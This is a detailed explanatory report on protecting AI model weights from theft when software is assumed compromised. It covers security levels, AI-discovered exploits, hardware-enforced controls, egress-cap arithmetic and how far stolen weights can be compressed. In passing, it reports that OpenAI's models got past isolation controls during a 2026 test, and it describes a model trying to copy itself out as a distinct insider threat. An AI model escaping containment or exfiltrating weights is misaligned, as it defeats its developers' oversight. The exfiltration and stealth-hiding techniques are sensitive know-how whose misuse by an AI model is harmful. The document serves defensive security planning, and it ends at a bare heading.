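# Protecting AI model weights when software cannot be trusted

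## What is being protected, and why software flaws now matter more

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the architecture, a fairly short description of how those numbers fit together, they make up the model. Anyone who has a copy can run it on their own machines, free of the developer's monitoring and usage rules. Weight security is the part of computer security that tries to keep copies where their owner put them. Much of it comes from long-standing practice at banks, armies and intelligence agencies. But weights are unusual to protect because they are a very large and valuable file that many machines must read continuously while answering questions from strangers on the internet.

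Much of the public work starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who takes them avoids almost all the cost of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND thought the thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. By 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked and could not be recovered.

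Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind AI systems, which is held in source code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation. The weights, by contrast, are a single digital object too large to memorize. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's own weights as "multi-terabyte".

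### Where the copies sit

There is never just one copy of a model's weights. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: the training cluster, the research environment, internal use, the public service that answers customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Copies also sit in storage, because developers keep snapshots saved during training. Anthropic serves its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which presumably puts working copies in data centres that other companies operate. Some copies have been kept in less secure places. Lisa Thiergart, in the talk *Security*, said that researchers' own hardware and laptops still sometimes held weights, and expected this to become less common.

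The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most demanding level of protection, lists four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (computing the model's answers), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (research into a model's inner workings). It would confine all four to a small isolated network called the weight enclave. Inference is the hardest to isolate because an inference server, which holds the weights and computes answers, has to exchange data with people outside.

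Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable but does much less for weights in use. To produce each token, the accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, that do a model's arithmetic) must multiply incoming numbers by the true values of the weights, layer after layer. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for models of this size. So while a model is answering questions, memory close to the processor holds readable weights. The design that Thiergart and colleagues propose allows for this. Data would be decrypted only inside the accelerator and encrypted again before leaving, with physical protection around the memory that holds the readable form.

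### The three steps of a theft

A thief working through computers has to get in, reach the weights, and carry them out.

To get in, an attacker needs any foothold inside the developer's network, which could come from a flaw in the browser on an employee's laptop, a stolen password, or a tampered update from a supplier. RAND catalogued 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and only four of them involve finding and exploiting software flaws to run unauthorised code. Others range from bribery and wiretaps to an armed break-in. RAND stressed that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another, and the recent evidence on software does not change that.

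Reaching the weights means moving from the foothold to a machine that holds them, or to an account that may ask for them. Here the intruder meets layer upon layer of software:

- the sandbox, which is supposed to confine a web page or program to its own corner of a machine;
- the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what every program on the machine may touch;
- the system that checks identities and permissions across the network;
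- the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and keeps them apart;
- the programs that schedule jobs on the cluster and serve the model, with the drivers that operate the accelerators;
- firmware, the software stored in a device that runs it below the operating system.

An intruder who exploits a kernel flaw on the right machine can bypass several other layers of defense, because the kernel can usually read whatever the programs it runs can read.

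Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of a network. This is usually the easy part of stealing a secret, because a password or a design document fits in one message. Moving terabytes of model weights takes time and leaves traces, and RAND saw their size as a reason to think theft would be easier to monitor or prevent. But in an ordinary network, the devices that count and block outgoing traffic also run software, and an intruder who controls them can turn off the counting.

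### How strong an attacker

The protection needed depends on who is attacking. RAND defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers' operations each should stop. It worked with about thirty experts to draw up a list of measures for each level.

| Level | Operations a system should stop | RAND's examples | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
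| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to mount over 100 such operations a year | Four |
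| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | Eight |

A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against such states.

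Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at the top of the scale as an operation equivalent to about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It has a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. Their main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to take. They also treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, though the first draft has no measures specifically for it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them during a test.

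### Unknown flaws, in bulk

In 2024, state attackers stood out partly because of their stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND asked for four independent layers at SL4 partly because states have large numbers of zero-days. Zero-days "at scale" were also among the attack vectors on which its experts disagreed most. Results from 2026 suggest that a large stock of zero-days is no longer especially hard to build.

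The first came from Anthropic in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the company's new model in an isolated container with a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most promising. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. One exploit gave an attacker with network access but no account complete control of a machine running the FreeBSD operating system. Another chained four browser flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

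Mythos Preview produced far more working exploits than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test was easier than attacking a browser in use, because Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already patched the flaws and the exploits ran in the engine's stand-alone shell.

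Outsiders could only partly check these claims when Anthropic published them. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and posted cryptographic fingerprints of some of them, to compare with the full reports later. Hired specialists had reviewed 198 reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one grade in 98%. This is good evidence about the reports they reviewed, but weaker evidence about the thousands of others.

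Mythos Preview had more modest results against a production hypervisor. It found a flaw that let a hostile virtual machine write into its host's memory, even though the hypervisor was written in a language designed to rule out memory errors. It could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. The barrier between virtual machines and their host matters a good deal for weights in shared clouds.

In November, OpenAI ran an automated pipeline against the kernel of Linux, the operating system on which most servers run. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. The agents also built a working exploit for each, at roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities,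 OpenAI Says* (2026) puts the number of kernel flaws the model reproduced at 1,724, so the model apparently turned more than half of them into a full takeover.

There are two reasons to discount the headline figure of 948 flaws. First, people were already discussing a third of them in public (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*), which would leave about 630 that were not. Second, all 948 are local privilege escalations, which give full control of a machine only to someone who can already run a program on it with an ordinary user's rights. Unfortunately, an intruder has that access after the first step of a theft. The whole run cost about an eighth of one per cent of the budget that Thiergart and colleagues allow their attacker.

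Browser makers now have more security flaws to fix. A Taiwanese news report from late November (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*) put security fixes at 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. By April Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since found 81 more. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June.

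Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, thinks AI is moving fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, as they did with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program masses of random input until it crashes. But they warn that the transition may be tumultuous. Both predictions may well be right about software in general.

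The argument is weaker for weights. A developer has to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes on every machine that matters, while an intruder needs only one working chain of exploits at one moment. Even a thorough search seems to leave flaws unfound. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the AI system BigSleep found 45 flaws and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thought the method understated the overlap, and separate experiments put it nearer 60%, but even then each tool missed a good part of what the other could find. The engine is also just one component, and Nevo says leading AI developers can have codebases of up to billions of lines.

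### Assuming the software has already fallen

A defence of weights that depends on software having no exploitable flaws is therefore weak, at least against the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. RAND similarly advised in 2024 that, from SL4 upwards, developers should stop trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the most important points, and build the critical protections into dedicated hardware.

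The planning assumption is full software compromise, meaning that an intruder can run any code on every general-purpose computer inside the boundary. Permissions, logs, virus scanners and alarms that run on those computers then offer no protection, because the intruder can rewrite them. Most developers will face less than this on most days, but a control that survives full compromise will hold whether patching or exploitation is ahead that year. The assumption does not by itself give the intruder time alone with the machine to tamper with its hardware, the ability to break sound cryptography, or the help of two corrupt employees, which are separate threats that need separate evidence.

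The assumption covers general-purpose computers and leaves open whether it also applies to firmware on the small processors inside network cards, disks and accelerators. But firmware is code, and people can search it for flaws in the same way, so a control that depends on firmware deserves less confidence than one that depends on wiring.

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or radio emission, that reveals data. An eavesdropper normally relies on accidental leaks, but an intruder who controls the software can produce the signal deliberately, for instance by making a processor alternate between working and idling in a pattern that someone outside can measure.

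Assessing a control therefore requires identifying its trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and code that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For example, if weights are stored encrypted on the disk of an ordinary Linux server, the kernel can read the key once a program has loaded it into memory. The trusted computing base then includes the whole kernel, where OpenAI's pipeline found 948 ways to take control.

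## Sorting controls by what they assume about software

A simple test for any control on model weights is to ask what it still prevents under full software compromise, and what enforces it. Full software compromise means that an intruder can already run any code on every general-purpose computer inside the boundary.

Descriptions of controls often don't say how the control is enforced. A RAND table of measures for protecting weights has nineteen entries, including "Segment systems to protect those processing model weights" and "Isolate weight storage to prevent external access and interaction". An engineer could do either by unplugging a cable or by editing a settings file, but only unplugging the cable would stop an intruder who controls the software. Apart from guards and door controls, only one entry specifies hardware, and it covers weights stored on a disk.

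Here, a general-purpose computer is any machine that will run whatever program someone loads onto it. Servers and laptops count, as do most routers and firewalls, which have their own operating systems and let administrators manage them over the network.

### Four kinds of enforcement

The strongest controls rely on physics, or on the quantity of data a thief has to move. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that because weights are such large files, a limit on total uploads might stop a thief who had totally compromised the inference servers, while still letting the servers answer customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of a processor whose only link out can carry 100 gigabytes a day. An intruder with full control of the processor cannot send out more than that in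 a day. The operator cannot set the limit below what customers need, so this approach assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption in their draft standard, which requires some other control where it does not hold.

Air gaps, metal shielding against radio leaks, and data diodes also rely on physics. A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction, typically because one end has a light source and the other has only a detector. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility built around such diodes. A diode pointing inward prevents theft over that link. But an inference server also has to send answers out, and a diode on the outgoing path does not limit theft along it, so that path also needs a cap on outgoing data.

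The next group is small devices that contain code but do only one job, and nobody can load new programs onto them from the network they guard. Examples are a box that meters outgoing traffic, a sensor circuit that erases keys when someone opens a case, and encryptors that scramble traffic between two sites. Thiergart and colleagues would put two encryptors from different manufacturers in series on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one company's product alone would not expose the traffic.

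Cryptography can also protect weights when software cannot be trusted, if the keys are in hardware that the host computer cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator in the weight enclave to have its own protected key store and an identity key that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The accelerator can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of which chip it is and what code it is running. Whoever holds the weights can check this statement before sending them.

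The last group, ordinary software, includes most of what people usually mean by computer security: access rights, firewalls, sandboxes and monitoring. These controls prevent nothing under the test, which assumes an intruder has already fully compromised the software. They are still worth having, because a good sandbox or alarm may stop an intruder before they get that far.

It is easy to put a control in too strong a group. RAND's work on protecting research insights repeats its warning about trusting software from the fourth level upwards, yet at that level it calls for the kernel or hypervisor to separate research compartments. The kernel is a stronger barrier than an application, but after OpenAI's run of 948 kernel flaws, it has to count as ordinary software. RAND also calls for cryptographic separation between compartments, which should hold up better if the keys are in hardware.

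Human procedures are a layer on top, and they can rest on any of the four. For example, a rule may require people to enter a secure room one at a time, through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors. Either a guard or an automatic controller can operate the doors and count people. If the controller gets its list of authorised people from a server on the compromised network, the procedure depends on ordinary software even though it looks physical, and the intruder can add a name to the list.

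The table applies the test to individual controls.

| Control | What enforces it | Code it still relies on | What else must be true | Theft route it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit built into the link | Physics: the link has no faster mode | None, or fixed logic in the transmitter | The weights are far larger than the permitted output; no second link exists | Sending weights out over the network |
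| Inward-only link (data diode) | Physics: the inside end cannot transmit | None for the direction of flow | No other path leads out | Sending weights out over that link |
| Air gap | Physics: no cable or radio | None | Staff control every disk and device that crosses the gap | Remote entry; sending weights out over the network |
| Shielded rooms and filtered power | Physics: barriers to stray signals | None | Builders leave no gaps | Side channels |
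| Metering box on the outgoing link | Small device | The box's firmware | Nobody can reconfigure it from inside the network | Sending weights out over the network |
| Paired encryptors between sites | Small devices, using cryptography | Firmware of both encryptors | The two products share no flaw | Wiretaps |
| Tamper-responsive case | Small device: sensors that trigger key erasure | Firmware of the sensor controller | The sensors have power and notice the intrusion | Physical access to the hardware |
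| Weights decrypted only inside the accelerator | Cryptography, with the key in the chip | Chip firmware; the approved programs that use the weights | The chip resists physical attack; approved programs do not leak | Reading weights from the host, a disk or a cable |
| Attestation | Cryptography, with the key in the chip | Boot firmware; the software that checks the statement | Nobody has stolen the signing keys | Sending weights to a fake or altered machine |
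| Shared approval with split keys | Cryptography, with separately held keys | Firmware of the device that joins the keys; the screens that approvers read | The key holders do not collude | A single insider or stolen account |
| Inference verification | Software on a separate trusted machine | Everything that machine needs to run the model | The intruder cannot take over that machine | Weights hidden in the model's answers |
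| Access rights, firewalls, sandboxes | Ordinary software | Operating systems, hypervisor, identity system | The intruder has no working exploit | Entry and movement inside the network |
| Monitoring and alarms | Ordinary software | The programs that collect and store logs | The intruder has not reached those programs | Any route, if staff react in time |

Inference verification fits the scheme least well. A machine that recomputes a model's answers must hold the weights, and it runs much of the same software as the server it is checking. The machine is useful only if it stays outside the intruder's control, for example by accepting only prompts and answers over a narrow link. Even then, the intruder can choose some of what arrives over that link.

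The controls that pass the test also tend to be slow to build. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND thought some of the necessary measures could take five years, including completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts weights for use without letting them leave. Thiergart and colleagues add that a developer has to approach chip makers before a chip's architecture is settled, because nobody can add these hardware features afterwards.

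### Same name, different enforcement

A cap on outgoing data can be set in a router's configuration, but an intruder who controls the router, or the computer an administrator uses to manage it, can change the setting. The cap can instead be a physical limit of the link. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day is a little over nine million bits per second, and an early form of Ethernet ran at ten million, or 108 gigabytes a day. If a port's circuitry supports only that speed, no software can make it go faster. But most modern ports can run at several speeds, and software selects among them, so a gigabit port set to its slowest speed still relies on a configuration that an intruder can change.

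The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues calls for "hardware-enforced rate limiting" but does not specify the mechanism. A buyer would still need to find out whether anything inside the network can change the limit.

Shared approval controls also differ in how much they rely on software. The same standard allows either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows" for sensitive operations on weights. A workflow is usually a web application in which one employee submits a request and a second approves it. The application records both actions and releases the file. An intruder with full control of the server can forge both records in the database, or bypass the application and read the file directly.

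Split knowledge keeps the weights encrypted under a key that no single person has. The simplest scheme takes the key K, generates a random string A of the same length, and computes B by comparing K and A bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One person holds A and another holds B. Combining A and B in the same way gives back K, but either string alone contains no information about K. The scheme doesn't rely on an approval record, which an intruder could forge.

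The two strings still have to be joined inside protected hardware, because if they are joined in an ordinary server's memory, an intruder can wait for one legitimate approval and copy the whole key. The approvers also have to know what they are approving. If a compromised computer displays the request, they may approve something other than what they see.

Where the key is kept also matters. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, let strangers on the internet read pieces of a web server's memory, sometimes including its private key. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), uses it to illustrate the danger of loading keys into a networked program. A common remedy is to move the key to a separate user account on the same machine, so that a thief also has to get past the kernel's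 separation between users. This protects better against Heartbleed, but does nothing against an intruder who controls the kernel.

When a key is stored in a chip, programs on the host can request its use but cannot read it. This alone does not protect the weights, because if the chip decrypts whatever the host sends and returns the result, an intruder can get the weights without the key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require the accelerator to cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and to finish encrypting before restoring access. They also warn of composition attacks, in which an intruder combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that carries data out. Current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

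### Is any control free of code?

One objection to this sorting is that nearly everything in the table contains code somewhere. Network transmitters, encryptors, tamper sensors and electronic door locks often have small controllers inside them. Thiergart and colleagues more or less concede the point for chips, because firmware implements all the other protections and an attacker who can modify it can disable memory isolation, attestation and encryption together. A product may also depend on more code than its description suggests. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators offer memory isolation and code verification, but both depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the operating system. The trusted computing base therefore includes that processor as well as the accelerator.

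The objection is correct, but the amount of code varies enormously, and this affects how well anyone can check it. Leading AI developers can have billions of lines, as Nevo noted, while a box that only meters traffic might need a few thousand, which a small team could read in full. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, also becomes realistic at that size. RAND's design for secure inference data centres limits components to a minimum of purpose-built features and uses formal methods on those that need the highest assurance. The drawbacks are fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

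The amount of outside input a component has to interpret matters as well as its size. A browser has to interpret whatever a website sends, and each thing it interprets is an opportunity for an attacker. A device that lets through a fixed number of bits per second doesn't need to interpret them, so a maliciously crafted message has little to exploit. Encryptors are in between because they have to process network packets.

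Whether anyone can change the code remotely also matters. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even when the person installing it has full control of the host. This moves some of the risk to the manufacturer, because anyone who stole the signing key could produce firmware that every chip trusting that key would accept. Storing the code in read-only memory avoids this problem but also prevents anyone from fixing flaws in it.

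It may be possible to rely on software even less. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how one party could check another's use of AI hardware when neither trusts the other. The only components both parties trust are analog ones that people can inspect, and the rest of the security comes from repeated computation and cross-checks. Each side presumably still trusts some of its own digital equipment, so the design reduces reliance on code but does not eliminate it.

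This is a reason to expect fewer flaws in a small device and fewer chances to exploit them, but it doesn't prove that a given device is secure. The reason no longer applies if the manufacturer adds a web page for remote administration, which makes a metering box much more like a router.

### One open route

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a data centre only physically, for instance on a hard drive carried out of the front door, or through the internet connection. Several independent controls on one route reinforce each other because a thief has to beat them all, but controls on different routes do not, because the thief needs only one route. A perfect cap on the main connection does very little if someone has forgotten a maintenance link that is a thousand times faster.

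RAND's catalogue of attack vectors, which Nevo reproduces, includes some easily overlooked routes, such as less secure copies of sensitive data, vendors with access to information, and portable devices planted on site. Sensible practices also create some of the openings. RAND's list of weight controls recommends regular backups to protect against loss, but every backup is another copy to guard. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer too large for the enclave's outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media, so its safety depends on the encryption and on whoever carries the disks.

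Encryption also makes slow leaks more important. A side channel that carries a few bits per second is close to useless for moving terabytes of weights, but a typical encryption key is only 256 bits long, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs nothing else. A developer who relies on the secrecy of a key therefore has to close some slow leaks that would be tolerable if the defence relied on the size of the weights.

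### Distillation and research insights

All of these controls protect a file, but a competitor can get part of its value without taking it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, using programming interfaces, cloud providers, subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and a grey market of proxies that get around regional restrictions. In February, according to Lawfare, Anthropic had already reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

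An egress limit cannot help against distillation. At roughly four bytes of text per token, ten billion tokens are about 40 gigabytes, less than half of a daily cap of 100 gigabytes. They are also answers the service is meant to send. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. The first two measures are ordinary software, and all three depend on recognising the customer.

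How much a distiller gains is less clear. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the resulting models do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals but can sell for less, as the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Some details in the agencies' account look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released after mid-2025. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the model-by-model lists, but they do not undermine the general finding, which fits what the American companies had reported themselves.

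Research insights escape for a different reason. They have no "size defense", in RAND's phrase, and RAND saw no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in its workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. An air gap can protect the documents and code that describe an idea, but it can't stop researchers from talking about the idea outside work.

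RAND's main answer is to divide up the knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At the highest level, staff could not work remotely on the protected insights, their travel would be restricted, and they might have to live on site. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether this would be worthwhile, though both sides generally accepted the security need and the drawbacks.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief needs computing power, data and engineers to exploit it, but it can improve several generations of models. Guarding the weights also blocks one of the many ways insights can leak, because access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

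## Calculating how long theft takes when outgoing data is capped

A cap on outgoing data is one of the few controls whose effect anyone can estimate with simple arithmetic. Greenblatt's argument relies on a model's weights being far larger than its answers. Greenblatt considered the extreme case in which the servers send out less data over the model's whole working life than the weights contain. A cap at that level would make theft over the network impossible, however long an intruder controlled the servers.

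Greenblatt's argument that this might be achievable starts from how developers spend money. If a developer expected a model to process far more tokens in use than in training, it would do better to spend more on training a better one. So a developer's best model should process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a finding about how to get the most capable model from a given amount of computation, training takes about 20 tokens per weight. Most tokens processed in use are prompts, which come in and don't need to go out again. If a model processes as many tokens in use as in training, and a tenth of them are output, it produces two tokens per weight over its life. If it processes a hundred times as many, the top of his range, it produces 200 per weight.

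Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even if it did not guarantee this. He said he was not a security expert and that no experts had reviewed the piece.

### Output grew as forecast, models did not

An appendix to the essay projected model size and output for GPT-6. Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4 took up about a terabyte and each generation would be ten times larger, which makes GPT-6 100 terabytes. He put GPT-4's output at 2 trillion tokens every six months and assumed it would also grow tenfold per generation, which gives 200 trillion for GPT-6.

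The output forecast looks about right. In early 2026 Roy Rinberg, who works on compressing model answers, estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. He started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day, and guessed that OpenAI handles four times as much. He counted a trillion tokens as half a terabyte, but at two bytes each they take up two terabytes. He also assumed that half the tokens are output, while a commenter on his post thought a tenth was more plausible. Correcting the size and using the commenter's fraction gives about 0.8 terabytes a day. OpenAI's API alone was handling about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, which means 1.7 terabytes of output if a tenth of the tokens are output and each takes two bytes. One to two terabytes a day is 90 to 180 trillion tokens in six months across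 all of OpenAI's models.

The size forecast was much too high, as far as outsiders can tell. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion weights, which would take up 1.5 terabytes at four bits each or 3 terabytes at eight. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief, assumes 6 trillion weights and 6 terabytes for a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. These figures are Lucid's estimate, and an AI research tool produced the analysis behind much of the brief.

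Dividing one company's output by the size of other companies' models gives a crude estimate of roughly 15 to 60 output tokens per weight in six months. Greenblatt's looser prediction, that output would exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude, has held, but the two have not been about equal, as was hoped. He later wrote that the strategy looked somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models, although they can keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre and send out only the final answer.

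Setting a cap below the model's size therefore isn't enough to rule out theft from a busy public service, but the cap can still slow theft down.

### The formula

The time a theft takes is the amount of data the thief has to move, divided by the amount they can move each day:

**time = (weight size ÷ compression factor) ÷ (cap × usable share)**

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them. The usable share is the fraction of the cap that the thief can fill with stolen data.

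Fourfold compression shrinks a 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights to 0.5 terabytes. If outgoing data is capped at 1 terabyte a day, a thief who can use the whole cap needs half a day to send out the compressed weights, while one who can use only 5% of it needs 10 days.

The calculation changes if the developer serves the model from several sites. Each site holds a complete copy, so an intruder who controls ten sites can take a different tenth of the file from each. If each site has the same cap, a theft that would take half a day from one site takes 72 minutes from ten, and one that would take 10 days takes one day. The sites don't need to communicate during the theft, because the intruder can decide in advance which part to take from each. The time required depends on the sum of the caps at all the sites the intruder can reach, so opening another site with its own full cap makes theft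 faster if the intruder can reach that site too.

Limits on individual racks also add up across a site, because each rack can leak a different part of the model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimated that a group of 72 accelerators serving text needs to send out about 1.4 megabytes a second. Lucid Computing gives a figure of 1 to 2 megabytes a second for a similar rack. At 2 megabytes a second, a 6-terabyte model compressed fourfold would take nearly nine days to leave one rack, but a hundred racks could send it in about two hours. The cap should therefore be on the few cables that leave the building, with additional limits on individual machines.

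The usable share is the hardest term to estimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the number of customer accounts a thief might control. In its scenario, inspection of outgoing traffic forces the thief to hide stolen data inside ordinary answers. The service has 100 million daily users, the thief controls 200,000 of the accounts, and a tenth of what those accounts receive can be stolen data. The model has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. These assumptions give the following times.

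| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

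In the text-only case, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day and the thief gets 600 megabytes of it. The usable share is therefore 0.02%, which is 250 times smaller than the 5% in the example above. But if the equipment that inspects the traffic is compromised along with the servers, the thief can send plain data to any address, and the share could approach 100%.

Brown and colleagues also calculated the chance of finishing undetected, assuming the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. With text only, the compressed theft then succeeds 83% of the time and the uncompressed one about 0.2%. If the daily chance of detection is 1% instead, the compressed theft succeeds only 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the model favours faster thefts, because it keeps the detection rate fixed however much the thief sends.

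### How small stolen weights can get

Developers commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size to make them cheaper to run. A thief can compress a model further, because a model that serves customers has to run quickly in its compressed form, while a thief can unpack the file after stealing it and use computing time to repair the model.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They split the weights into short groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a table of typical patterns, storing only the entry's number. They then repeated the process on the remaining errors. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further to recover what it had lost.

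Brown and colleagues compressed the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. They then repaired the model using a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same repair scored 25.6%, roughly the score expected from guessing, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

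The larger model they tested, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and was only 65.5% even at 3 bits. They had repaired it with just 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so a thief who used more tokens would probably do better.

There is much less evidence for compression of 100-fold or more. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits each while keeping them numerically close to the originals. However, they did not fully evaluate the compressed model, and weights that are close on average may still make a poor model. None of the models they compressed was close in size to today's leading models. Fourfold compression is a safe minimum for planning, fourteenfold seems quite plausible, and a cautious defender might allow for 32-fold.

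In the worked example, 1.15 bits per weight would shrink the file to 144 gigabytes and the 10-day theft to about three days.

Developers could try to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Greenblatt suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found a mathematical way to undo much of one such rearrangement. They easily recovered a useful layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder, so rearranging the weights may still slow a thief down.

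### Three speeds of theft

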